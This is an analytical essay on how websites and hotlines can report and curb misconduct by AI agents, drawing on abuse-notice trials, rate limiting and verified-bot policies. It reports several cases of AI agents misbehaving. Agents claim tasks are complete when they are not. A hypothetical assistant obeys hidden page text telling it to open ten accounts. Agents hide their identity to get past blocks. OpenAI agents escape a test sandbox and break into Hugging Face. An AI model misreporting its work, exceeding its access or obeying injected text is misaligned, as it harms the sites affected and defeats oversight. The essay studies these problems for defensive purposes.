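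Automatic matching could remove most reports that don't describe real misconduct. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 reports a day, of which 50 describe real misconduct by its agent. A program looks for a session that fits each report, and passes 45 of the 50 good reports and 20 of the 950 others. Staff then have 65 reports to read instead of 1,000, but they miss five of the good ones. If the program accepted only reports with a valid signature, it would reject every complaint about an unsigned session, including those about agents that avoid signing. A better filter would also be able to match reports by order number, email address or exact time.

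Matching a report to the assistant's sessions can expose a crude false accusation, because an invented sign-up has no corresponding session, but it doesn't expose a site that provokes the misconduct it reports. A ticket seller that wanted to discredit assistant.example could hide text on its page telling the assistant to open ten accounts, then complain when it did. The signatures, times and accounts would all be real. The assistant's operator could discover the trick only if it had kept a copy of the page as the assistant saw it. The report would still have some value, because an assistant that obeys hidden text has a flaw the operator should fix.

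Recipients can also filter reports by sender. A site could prove that it controls tickets.example by placing a code from the operator on that domain, which would stop strangers from complaining in its name. The operator could limit how many unproven reports it accepts from each sender and read those from senders with a good record first. The Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms to prioritize notices from "trusted flaggers", which are expert bodies approved by national authorities, and to suspend the handling of notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

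These rules favour large and frequent reporters. A shop that complains only once has no record of past reports, and an individual may have no domain to prove control of. Some people have good reason to withhold their names, such as a maintainer who fears another attack by the agent's owner. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports. An operator could accept anonymous reports but give them less weight until it finds a matching session, which is better evidence than the reporter's name.

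Two new hotlines let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). An agent may be the only outsider that sees the misconduct, for instance when a shop's sales agent negotiates with a customer's assistant at night. It can also record exact times and messages with almost no effort, which removes the staff time that discourages the ticket site from reporting.

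Agents can also easily produce reports in bulk. One badly configured agent could send thousands in an hour, and a hostile company could direct its agents to accuse a competitor's. An agent could also file a false report because someone hid an instruction in an email it read. Its account needs checking even when nobody has interfered, because agents in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues reported tasks complete when they were not. A hotline could ask each reporting agent to sign its report with its operator's key, so that an identifiable company answers for the volume and accuracy of what its agents send. The hotline could then apply the same limits to that company as to any other reporter, and require a matching session before anyone restricts the accused agent.

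## What trials of abuse notices show

Internet security has relied on outsiders' complaints for decades. Someone who finds a hacked website that spreads malicious software usually cannot repair it and can only send an abuse notice to the site's owner or its hosting provider, the company whose servers the site runs on. The recipient is often free to ignore the notice. Researchers have run controlled trials to see what recipients do, and the results bear on the last two steps a third-party report must complete, which are reaching someone able to act and getting that person to act.

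### How much difference a notice makes

Some owners clean up their sites without any notice, so a trial needs a comparison group that receives none. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, used reports that the public submitted to StopBadware, a non-profit organisation, over two months in autumn 2011. One day after a detailed notice, 32 per cent of the notified sites were clean, compared with 13 per cent of the sites that received no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62 and 45 per cent.

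Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, ran a randomised trial on 486 websites infected by Asprox, a network of hijacked computers. Their list of sites came from a private source that had shared it with nobody else, so other people's complaints were less likely to affect the comparison. They sent no notice about 246 of the sites. For the other 240, they wrote to both the hosting provider and the site's owner, from an individual's Gmail address, a university address or StopBadware. The notices differed only in the sender's address and a link to clean-up advice. Asprox changed its behaviour partway through, so they analysed two waves separately.

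| Sender of the notice | First wave: sites | Clean after 16 days | Second wave: sites | Clean after 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 35% | 229 | 26% |
| Individual | 23 | 70% | 57 | 49% |
| University | 17 | 65% | 61 | 44% |
| StopBadware | 20 | 81% | 62 | 48% |

The second wave is the better guide because the first had only 17 sites without a notice. In the second wave, about 74 of every 100 sites without a notice stayed infected, compared with about 53 of every 100 with one. Notices thus led to the cleanup of about 21 of every 74 sites that would otherwise have stayed infected, or 28 per cent. The same calculation gives 31 per cent for Vasek and Moore's trial. In the ticket case, the invented figures for the last two links multiply to 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5). The match is a coincidence, but it suggests that those two figures were not unreasonably pessimistic.

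Newer studies cover more sites but are harder to interpret. *ReDence* (2026) describes a tool for finding scam websites. The tool's developers reported 4,042 sites to their hosting providers and to four browser protection systems. Within a week, the share of sites offline rose from 17.7 to 41.3 per cent. Of the 71 providers, 27 never answered and 18 only acknowledged the report. The other 26 confirmed that the reports had helped them take down 583 sites, or 14 per cent of those reported.

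The rise in offline sites probably overstates the effect of the reports, since some scam sites would have disappeared anyway. In *INFERMAL* (2025), researchers reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars, the companies that register domain names. Those domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for domains the researchers had not reported. The researchers suggest that the registrars may already have subscribed to lists of abusive domains, or that other people were reporting domains at the same time. A report adds little if the recipient already has the information. An agent operator often can't see the effects of its agent's actions on someone else's site, so a report from that site is more likely to tell the operator something new.

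### What the notice says and who sends it

Vasek and Moore also tested notices that barely described the infection, and these worked about as well as no notice. A second notice from another source made no difference.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of organisations about security weaknesses, such as industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. They varied the recipient, the language, the amount of detail and whether the message linked to a website with more information. The best method was to put the details in the message and send it directly to the contact listed in WHOIS, the public register of who holds a domain or network address. Even so, most recipients took no action, many repairs were partial, and repeat notices did not lead to more repairs.

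Recipients are more likely to read details in the message itself than details behind a link. In the trial by Çetin and colleagues, only 9 per cent of the hosting providers opened the linked page of clean-up advice. This is a reason for the ticket site to list the ten sign-up times and order numbers in its complaint rather than invite the operator to ask for them.

The sender's reputation made no statistically significant difference in either wave. The first wave is only weak evidence that reputation doesn't matter, because StopBadware's notices did 16 points better than the university's and groups of about 20 sites are too small to rule out a real difference. In the second wave, the groups were about three times as large and all three senders got nearly the same results.

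Interviews with staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries suggest a reason (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025, *Behind the Curtain*). Most said they judged a notice by its evidence, such as logs or a demonstration of the problem, and distrusted the sender only when the address looked random. A company that wants to deal with abuse could therefore take a notice seriously even if it came from a small shop without a reputation in security.

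### Reaching someone with power over the cause

Many notices never arrive. According to *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), more than half the emails in some earlier studies bounced because the WHOIS record was wrong or the domain lacked the usual contact addresses. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) compared letters and emails with a control group of 304 recipients who got neither, and found that letters worked better than emails. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) says bulk email has also become harder to use because of defences against spam and phishing, and because some companies hand their vulnerability reports to outside platforms, which puts another firm between the sender and the people responsible.

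A trusted intermediary can help, but the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues got better results by writing directly to WHOIS contacts than by going through national computer emergency teams. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) reports much higher repair rates from three campaigns about a flaw in the system that translates domain names into network addresses. In one, the researchers wrote to 168 national teams and linked to a page where each could compare its country with the others. About 2 per cent of the teams replied that the problem was outside their mandate. After all three campaigns, owners had fixed 98 per cent of the vulnerable domains and 54 per cent of the vulnerable name servers. These before-and-after figures span more than a year, so they include repairs that owners would have made anyway.

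A notice can also reach a company that controls only part of the problem. The hosting staff whom Stivala and colleagues interviewed would usually remove a phishing page or block the site that carried it, but they thought the customer was responsible for the vulnerable website software that had let the attacker in. Staff had little reason to do more, because customers pay little for hosting and attackers break into many sites every day. The researchers put the usual repair rate for reported web vulnerabilities at 20 to 30 per cent. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, began an experiment on more than 24,000 domains because the vast majority of systems had stayed unrepaired after earlier notices.

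### The cost of ignoring a notice

The companies in these studies differ in how willing they are to help, and the best evidence about a reluctant one comes from a hosting provider that Dutch investigators raided in 2020. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) analysed 1.3 million abuse reports that the company had received over nine years and found that it had passed on 2.6 per cent to the client responsible. Most of the reports concerned copyright. Of the rest, the company passed on 9.7 per cent.

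The table shows how much the result depended on who was complaining.

| Reporter and subject | Source of influence | Reports passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus, servers that control hijacked computers | Its blocklists can cut off the host's clients | 84% |
| Netcraft, phishing | Checks its reports carefully and monitors the page afterwards | 72% |
| Spamhaus, spam | Can get the host's email refused | 60% |
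| NetResult, copyright | Little | 0.3% |
| An automated trap for comment spam | None | None of 30,467 |

Spamhaus publishes lists of addresses that send spam, which other companies use to refuse mail. It first lists the offending address and tells the host. If nothing changes, it can list the neighbouring addresses and finally the whole network. In 2011, a host admitted to a client that it had ignored the first listings, and that thousands of people could no longer send email because of that client.

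The company's priorities followed this pressure more closely than the seriousness of the abuse. Industry guidelines rank malware and phishing above spam, yet the company passed on 19 per cent of spam reports and 8.6 per cent of those about malware, phishing and password guessing. Government pressure probably also led the company to set up an online form for reports of child sexual abuse material, and 94 per cent of reports sent through it reached the client quickly. A Canadian hotline kept reporting by email and received more than 38,000 automatic replies with instructions to use the form.

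This is an observational study of one disreputable company, so it cannot show how much of the difference was due to the reporters' power. Spamhaus may, for example, have sent better evidence. Passing on a report also doesn't mean the client stopped. But the study qualifies the finding that reputation hardly matters. A host that wants to remove malware may act on a stranger's evidence, while one that profits from the client may need a reason to fear the sender before it acts.

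The burden can also fall on the person who has to make the repair. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied quarantine, in which a network isolates a vulnerable device until its owner fixes it. An agent operator could similarly stop the assistant from opening accounts until the operator has found the fault.

### Email feedback loops

Email has a system that turns individual complaints into pressure on the sender without anyone having to write a report. *Feedback loop (email)* describes the main steps.

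1. The service subscribes to the feedback loop of a mailbox provider, such as Yahoo.
2. A recipient marks the newsletter as spam.
3. The mailbox provider automatically sends the service a complaint in a standard format, with the message attached.
4. The service uses details in the message to work out which customer sent it and to whom.
5. The service takes the recipient off the list. If the shop attracts many complaints, the service can warn it or close its account.
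6. If the complaints continue, the mailbox provider may send the service's mail to spam folders or refuse it, including mail from other customers.

The last step gives the service a reason to act against a paying customer. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, notes that recipients use these complaints to find fraudulent accounts and compromised networks, or to notify a customer further down the chain.

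A single complaint means little, because people also press the spam button to leave mailing lists they joined. The complaint rate is more useful. If a shop sends 20,000 newsletters and gets 100 complaints, its rate is 0.5 per cent. That stands out if other customers of the same email service average 0.05 per cent, even though some of the 100 people had signed up. Some mailbox providers supply only complaint totals. A list kept by M3AAWG, an industry group that fights messaging abuse, includes Gmail and one of Microsoft's services among them.

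Falk (2011) wrote in *Complaint Feedback Loop Operational Recommendations* that such loops had existed for more than a decade. Their survival suggests that mailbox providers and senders find them worth running, but it does not show how much spam they prevent, because filters, blocklists and senders' own checks operate at the same time. To measure that, a trial would have to withhold complaints about some randomly chosen accounts and compare what those accounts sent afterwards with what the other accounts sent.

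### How far the analogy extends to AI agents

*Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* distinguishes the person who reports abuse, the intermediary, and the owner of the resource that causes it. In the ticket case, these are the ticket site, the assistant's operator and the customer. Like a bulk-mail service, the operator can warn a customer or close an account. It can also change the assistant's instructions for all its customers at once, whereas each hacked website needs its own repair.

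Finding the right company may be easier too. *ReDence* had to deal with 71 providers. A shop that mostly sees ChatGPT Agent and Muse has to find a working contact at only two companies, and can then reuse those contacts. This advantage disappears with agents that people run on their own computers. Large operators also depend on access to other companies' sites, so the threat of being blocked or losing verified status could serve the same purpose as a Spamhaus listing.

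The comparison is weaker when an agent does all its harm in one act. An infected website keeps attacking visitors until someone cleans it, so a repair on the fourth day still protects later visitors. In Çetin and colleagues' trial, the sites that recovered after a notice typically took between one and a half and four days. The ticket assistant, by contrast, finishes its ten sign-ups within an hour. A report can prevent the next such purchase, but the site has to cancel the tickets already bought or absorb the loss. A transfer out of a bank account may be irreversible by the time anyone reads the complaint.

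Misconduct by an agent is also harder to confirm. A hosting provider can usually visit a reported page and see the malware. In the second Asprox wave, the page often showed an error message to anyone who didn't arrive through a link in one of the criminals' emails, and the researchers think this is one reason hosts cleaned fewer sites. An agent operator always has this problem, because it can't revisit a sign-up that is already over. It can only check its own records.

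The operator and the site may then disagree about whether the conduct was wrong. A customer may have wanted the cheap seats, and the operator may think the site's terms unreasonable, whereas nobody defends malware on a hacked site. Copyright complaints are therefore a closer comparison than malware reports. The Dutch company told a client who asked about American copyright law that it was not in the United States, and it passed on only 0.4 per cent of copyright reports. An operator might treat a shop's terms the same way unless a court or an important site took them seriously.

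The largest difference with AI agents is that the cause of the misconduct may lie inside the model. A bulk-mail service removes the source of the spam when it closes a spammer's account, but closing the ticket customer's account would leave the model unchanged, and only the developer can retrain it. The interviews by Stivala and colleagues suggest that the operator might deal with the visible abuse and leave the cause to somebody else.

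A feedback loop for agents would therefore have to group complaints by type of conduct rather than by customer. Suppose 1,000 customers each have an assistant that abuses trials at one shop, and every shop complains. An operator that sorted the complaints by customer would find one per account, which would look like noise, while sorting by conduct would show 1,000 complaints about the same fault. The standard format would need a field for what the agent did. Email complaints don't need one because the offending message is attached.

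### A trial with agent operators

The trials described above sent notices to website owners, hosting providers, registrars and network operators, but not to companies that run AI agents. Their results can suggest what a good report looks like, but not how often an agent operator will act on one.

A trial of reports about AI agents could use the same design as the trials of abuse notices. Several sites would collect incidents, report a random half of them to the agents' operators, and check whether the conduct in each incident stopped. If reports raised the share of resolved cases from 26 to 47 per cent, as in the second Asprox wave, the trial would need about 80 incidents in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

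Such a trial could miss the effect of reporting because agents share faults. If all 160 incidents involved the same assistant and its operator corrected it after the first report, the conduct would stop in both groups, and the trial would show no difference even though the report had worked. Assigning whole operators to one group or the other would avoid this, but there may be too few large operators for a reliable comparison.

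Researchers could instead report several kinds of misconduct, such as trial abuse, excessive requests and unwanted messages, each on its own randomly chosen date. If each kind declined soon after its own date and not before, the reports would be the likely cause. The operator would also eventually hear about every problem. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* addressed the same ethical problem by emailing everyone who was still vulnerable after a month, including the control group.

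## Rate limits, blocks and the threat of losing verified status

Even a successful complaint may take days to change what an agent does. In the meantime, the ticket site can slow or block the agent without anyone else's help. In the autumn of 2026, several large companies did this to well-known agents. These measures protect the site, but they may leave the agent's operator and developer unaware that anything went wrong.

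### How a rate limit works

A rate limit caps how many requests a client may make in a given time. Sites often enforce it with a token bucket, in which each client starts with a maximum number of tokens and uses one for every request. The site adds tokens at a steady rate until the client is back at the maximum. When a client has no tokens left, the site refuses its requests, usually with error code 429.

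A client can make at most b + rt requests during a period t, because it can spend the b tokens it had at the start and the rt tokens the site adds. With a capacity of 100 tokens and a refill rate of 10 a second, the limit is 700 requests in the first minute. The capacity allows short bursts, such as when a browser loads a page full of images, and the refill rate sets the long-run average.

A client with n identities has n buckets, so it can send at most n(b + rt) requests in time t. A scalper who signs requests under 50 domains could send 35,000 requests in the first minute without exceeding the limit on any one domain.

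The ticket site could limit trial accounts in the same way, with one token for each sign-up. The result depends on what the site counts as one client. If it counts email addresses and allows one trial for each, the assistant's ten addresses still get ten trials. If it counts Signature-Agent URLs, all of the assistant's customers share a bucket. If those customers together normally open 40 trial accounts an hour, the limit has to be at least 40 to avoid turning away honest customers, and ten extra sign-ups by one customer may not stand out. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a similar compromise for internet addresses, in which a site that allows each client 10 requests a second might allow 100 from an address that it thinks several people share.

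A limit on the operator's hashed identifier for each customer would work better. With a capacity of one and a refill rate of one a year, the first sign-up would succeed and the site would refuse the other nine. But the customer could get around this by opening nine more accounts with the assistant's operator.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a new identity. If each discount is worth v dollars and each new identity costs c dollars, an identity that is good for b + rt discounts is profitable when v(b + rt) is more than c, so the site has to keep b + rt below c/v. If a discount is worth $10 and a new account with the operator costs $25, c/v is 2.5, and the site can safely allow two discounts per identity. If a new account costs $5, c/v is 0.5, and even one discount per identity is profitable. Any limit low enough to deter the abuse would then also shut out every honest newcomer,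 so the site would have to require identities that cost more or offer a smaller discount.

### Limits that need no named user

A hashed identifier lets a site recognise a customer on every visit and so build up a profile of them. Anonymous credentials are meant to enforce a limit without this loss of privacy. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) starts from Privacy Pass, an existing standard, and explains how an AI platform could use it.

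1. The customer logs in to the assistant's operator, which allows each customer a fixed number of tokens, such as 100 an hour.
2. For each token, the customer's software picks a long random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer, the company that signs the tokens.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
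5. The assistant gives the number and the signature to the ticket site, which checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number there before.

The issuer never saw the original number, so it can't tell which customer the token belongs to, even if it compares records with the ticket site. The customer can't forge extra tokens. The operator has a reason to enforce the cap, because the issuer may stop trusting an operator that gives out too many tokens.

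Privacy Pass is a limited defence against misbehaving agents. A site can refuse an abusive request, but it can't cancel the customer's remaining tokens. The cap also covers all sites together, and each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic. Two newer designs address some of these problems. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun and Wood, 2025) describes a credential that a client can use a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the uses. According to Cloudflare, the client can safely use its full allowance at every site that accepts the credential. The other design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, puts a hidden counter in the credential. After each use, the site issues a replacement with a new count, so it can reduce an abusive client's allowance without learning who the client is.

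Both designs work best when one company issues the credentials and checks them. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) proposes dividing the work between "anchors", which know a client and vouch for it, and "moderators", which control access to a site. The ticket customer's bank could be an anchor, and the ticket site could be its own moderator. The bank would give the customer an endorsement, and the site would exchange it for a credential that allows one trial. The site would learn that one of the anchors it trusts had vouched for the customer, but not which one. If the assistant then broke the site's terms, the site could downgrade the credential, and the customer would bear the consequences without losing their anonymity.

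MOLE has the same multiplication problem as the token bucket. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that a malicious user who holds E endorsements and can make X requests before losing a credential can make X × E requests in total. If the customer's bank, email provider, phone company and favourite shop each supplied one endorsement, the customer could open four trial accounts. Trusting more anchors lets a site serve more honest strangers but also gives abusers more identities, so anchors have to ration their endorsements.

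The same privacy makes it harder to report misconduct. If the ticket site doesn't know which anchor vouched for the customer, it has nobody to complain to. The July 2026 draft has a section on feedback to anchors, but so far it contains only a note to discuss ways to measure each anchor's rate of abuse. Such a rate could show that an anchor vouches for too many abusers, but not what any individual agent did.

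Cloudflare says a system can have only two of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable. It knows of no widely used system that makes the same party anonymous and accountable. It also acknowledges that a system for proving good behaviour could later require proof of something else, such as an Apple or Google account.

Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) raises a similar concern about device attestation, in which hardware makers certify the software on a user's device and could therefore decide which operating systems and browsers sites accept. Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and the shop platform Shopify also support PACT, a plan for anonymous tokens, but Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* notes that it has no launch date. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes another system for limiting bots without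 tying a request to a particular sender. For now, sites facing misconduct mostly have to use cruder tools.

### What the developer learns from a refusal

Suppose the ticket site refuses the assistant's second sign-up with an error code. The assistant may tell its customer only that it could get just one discount. The assistant's operator learns more only if the software records the refusal and somebody collects such records from many sessions and treats them as possible signs of misconduct. The developer learns of the refusal only if the operator reports it or the developer looks for refusals in its own records of calls to the model.

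Most refusals are weak evidence about an agent's conduct, because the site may be overloaded, may have misjudged an internet address, or may refuse all agents. Suppose sites refuse 4,000 of an assistant's visits in a day, and 20 of those refusals follow misconduct. An operator that examined each refusal would find misconduct in one of every 200. It would do better to look for patterns, such as many shops accepting the assistant's first sign-up and refusing the next one.

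It would help more if sites gave a reason with each refusal. If the ticket site answered "one trial per person", the operator could search for that phrase. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) argues that sites lack a simple standard way to state detailed policies for agents, and that many resort to blanket refusals, CAPTCHAs and strict rate limits. If a site published its rules in a form that software could read, it could name the exact rule an agent had broken.

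Clear refusals can also help malicious developers. Lee and Elmore warn that someone who always gets the same error can test a site's defences until they find a way through. Cloudflare therefore plans to let sites answer suspected bots at random with a block, a challenge or normal access. Another option, AI Labyrinth, leads unauthorised bots through endless generated pages and can feed them false prices. If a site mistook a legitimate assistant for a malicious bot, the assistant's operator would receive either random errors or false data and could learn little from them. Lee and Elmore instead describe a queue for legitimate agents, which would slow them down without refusing them.

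Cloudflare is the closest known example of a company that treats responses to refusals as evidence of conduct. On 16 October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a system that continuously checks whether the bots on its verified list respect robots.txt files and 429 errors. An agent that keeps sending requests after a 429 reveals more about its behaviour than the error alone does. Because Cloudflare handles traffic for many sites, it is also well placed to distinguish an agent that ignores everyone's limits from one that has met a single strict site.

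The ticket assistant would probably pass these checks. Its ten sign-ups were too few to trigger an ordinary rate limit, and a site can use robots.txt to specify which pages a program may visit, but not how many trials a person may have. Cloudflare receives the results of the checks and might not share them with the developer. No AI developer or agent operator is known to collect refusals from other companies' sites and examine them for signs of misconduct.

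### The blocks of autumn 2026

Until recently, shops mostly watched AI traffic without interfering. According to Maynard, Akamai found that commerce companies only monitored more than 90 per cent of AI bot activity and allowed about three-quarters of the rest without restriction, so they restricted at most about 2.5 per cent. The arrival of consumer assistants changed this, at least for some large companies. Maynard lists the following measures.

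| Company | What it did |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocked Muse on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant |
| JPMorgan | Blocked outside agents from customers' accounts on 13 October |
| Citi | Restricted outside agents |
| Charles Schwab | Stopped agents that tried to move clients' money |
| Bank of America | Required a person's approval before money leaves an account |

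Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. The banks' main difficulty was that they couldn't tell which actions a customer had asked for. Several banks are moving towards a compromise that lets an agent read an account but not act on it. Maynard points out that this leaves many other actions undecided, such as changing an address or redeeming a reward.

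Users have also complained that Yelp, eBay, Zillow, Pizza Hut, Adidas and several airlines blocked their agents. Some of these companies may have decided to refuse agents. At others, existing bot defences may have reacted to automated purchases without anyone having decided how to treat agents.

Amazon had an earlier, similar dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a customer's behalf. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of disguising Comet's activity as ordinary Chrome browsing and of entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. It argued that this put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse. Perplexity replied that an assistant acting for a user should have the same rights as that user and does not need to announce itself. It accused Amazon of wanting to keep shoppers in front of its advertisements. In March 2026, a federal judge granted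 Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that a customer's permission to enter an account is not the same as Amazon's permission. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

Both companies' arguments fit their commercial interests. Amazon sells advertising on its shopping pages and has its own shopping assistant, so a rival's agent could cost it money even if the agent behaved perfectly. Perplexity needs access to shops if people are to find Comet useful. Whether an agent should identify itself doesn't depend on either interest. Amazon's complaint about disguise would be reasonable even if it had no advertising to protect, and Amazon could still refuse an agent that identified itself.

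The banks have a stronger safety argument, because a mistaken transfer may be hard to reverse. But Maynard compares the situation to the 2010s, when services such as Plaid used customers' passwords to collect data from their bank accounts. The banks resisted at first, and the industry later moved to standard connections. If that happens again, some of the current blocks will last only until the parties negotiate access.

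Network companies can also profit from a site's decision to refuse agents. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) promotes tools that let site owners choose who gets in and charge for access. Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that Cloudflare has extended paid access from crawlers to any kind of visitor. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's customers can also block some agents on only the pages that carry advertisements. An agent's operator can't infer from such a block that the agent did anything wrong, since the site may only want to be paid.

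### Why sites block and agents hide

For the ticket site, a complaint costs more than a block and is less certain to work. Suppose the assistant's customers abuse trial offers, which costs the site $90 a month. A complaint might take an hour of staff time, worth $40, and have a 30 per cent chance of ending the abuse, which is roughly how well notices worked in the trials on hacked websites. A block on assistant.example takes a few minutes and stops everything the assistant does under that identity.

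But a block also turns away honest customers. If they place 200 orders a month through the assistant, at a profit of $3 each, a block would save the site $90 but lose it $600, so the site would do better to complain. If they place only ten orders, the block would lose only $30, and the site would do better to block. Sites therefore have the strongest reason to report the agents that bring them business, and may silently block little-known agents that behave just as badly.

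More precise tools further weaken a site's incentive to report. If each customer has a hashed identifier, the ticket site can block the one who abused its trials and keep the other 200 orders. This is better for honest customers, but it removes the site's main reason to write to the operator, so other shops that would have benefited from a correction remain exposed.

Blocking identified agents also gives their operators a reason to hide them. OpenAI, for example, advises customers to have a blocked dot retry from their own computer, where it doesn't sign its requests. Suppose 70 per cent of sites accept the signed dot and 80 per cent accept the unsigned one, independently of each other. A customer who follows the advice gets through at 94 per cent of sites (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8), including 24 per cent where the block has only replaced an identified visitor with an anonymous one.

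OpenAI's advice has a reasonable justification, since the customer asked for the task and many refusals come from automatic defences rather than a considered policy. But the advice also applies to sites that have deliberately refused the dot, perhaps because of misconduct. If sites gave reasons, OpenAI could tell these refusals apart, allowing a retry after an unexplained error and telling the dot to stop when a site cites a rule.

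With the same invented figures, an operator that cared only about access and did not retry would leave its agent unsigned, because 80 per cent is better than 70. Cloudflare acknowledges that some clients avoid identification because they expect to be blocked. But hiding does not always work. Amazon recognised Muse without a signature and blocked it.

Sites could reduce agents' incentive to hide by treating identified agents better. Maynard recommends that sites let agents browse freely, check them more closely at checkout and require verification for further access. He warns against giving privileges to an agent that a site recognises only by its behaviour, because a malicious program could imitate that behaviour. A signature is much harder to copy. But if signing alone earns better treatment, an agent whose operator ignores complaints is treated as well as one whose operator deals with them.

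### Verified status and the duty to act on complaints

Cloudflare makes better treatment depend partly on how an operator handles complaints. Its BotBase directory covers both well-behaved and badly behaved bots and agents, while its earlier directory contained only well-behaved ones. To be "verified", an agent must declare itself honestly and not abuse the trust it has earned. Lee and Elmore write that agents that abuse this trust will lose the status.

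Verified status does not guarantee an agent access to every site. Search Engine Journal reports that, under the revised definition, access also depends on the agent's category. But Cloudflare's basic advice to most sites is to allow verified bots and agents, so the status is valuable to an agent's operator.

The accountability part of Trusted Agent Delegation would require operators to deal with customers whom sites report for abuse, much as email services respond to spam complaints. Cloudflare plans to require operators to show evidence of the controls they use to hold their users accountable before it grants them verified status. It gave no date for this change, according to Biometric Update. In a poll of 2,026 US adults by the fraud prevention company SEON, 65 per cent said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud, so holding operators accountable fits what many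 people already expect.

Much will depend on what Cloudflare accepts as evidence. An operator could show a written abuse policy and a contact address without reading its messages. Records of past complaints would be better evidence, particularly the share that led to a correction and how long the corrections took. Cloudflare could also test operators by sending them complaints about sessions it arranged itself and checking whether they found the right customer. This would be a lot of work, because the directory has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week.

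The duty would be new, at least compared with Cloudflare's older rules. An April 2024 copy of its *Verified Bots Policy* gives examples of reasons to remove a service from the list, including internet addresses shared with others, unfixed security holes, and traffic that does not match the service's stated purpose. None of the examples concerns complaints about a service's users.

In August 2025, Cloudflare removed a well-known company, Perplexity, from its verified list, saying that Perplexity's crawlers did not follow sites' instructions. It also added rules to detect those crawlers. But Comet, a Perplexity product that runs on the customer's computer, still completed its tasks under Cloudflare's free controls in later tests by Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria.

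The threat of losing verified status is only as strong as the advantage that status gives. Suppose verified agents get into 90 per cent of sites and agents that don't identify themselves get into 80 per cent. An operator gains ten percentage points by signing its agents' requests and dealing with complaints, and might decide that this isn't worth the effort. If sites learned to detect unidentified agents and admitted them only half the time, the gain would be 40 points. Better detection could make operators more responsive to complaints even if nobody used it to file complaints. Companies that never had verified status have no status to lose yet, and agents that people run on their own computers may have no operator to punish.

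Becker, who wrote Cloudflare's proposal, also worries about strictness, arguing that well-behaved agents need more access because users will otherwise switch to agents that ignore the rules. This makes it hard to punish a popular assistant. If it lost its verified status, many honest customers would suffer for the conduct of a few, which is the problem Trusted Agent Delegation is supposed to solve. A warning period or a limit on certain actions, such as opening accounts, would be a more credible threat than complete removal.

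The new duty would also give Cloudflare more control over the list, since it would decide which complaints are valid and whether an operator's response was good enough. Agent Community objects to Cloudflare's control of the list, though it has a commercial interest as the applicant for the .agent internet domain. Cloudflare also sells protection to the sites that complain and provides infrastructure for some of the agents they complain about. Rijo notes that the members of the coalition behind the proposal are unnamed. An operator accused by a competitor would need to see the evidence and be able to appeal to someone other than Cloudflare.

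Another weakness is that the duty concerns abusive users. In the ticket case, the operator could satisfy Cloudflare by closing the customer's account without correcting the assistant. If Cloudflare wants complaints to lead operators to correct agents as well as punish users, it could ask them to show that the conduct did not recur with other customers and that they told the developer when the model was at fault.

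## What the incidents of 2026 show about who notices and who is told

During 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems without permission, mostly while the companies were training or testing their models. The published dates show how long it took to notice the intrusions and to work out whose agents were responsible. RubyGems, which distributes code packages for the Ruby programming language, noticed an attack within a day but apparently did not learn who was behind it for four months.

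### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they got out and looked for material that would help them solve the test. The dates come from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The agents reach the public internet |
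| 11–13 July | They compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has already contained the intrusion, discloses it and says that it does not know which model was involved |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as one of its customers, whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, and nobody sees a link to Hugging Face |
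| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. It then used AI to reconstruct over 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job it says would usually take days. The safeguards on the first models it tried blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A small site would probably have had neither the detection software nor the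 machines.

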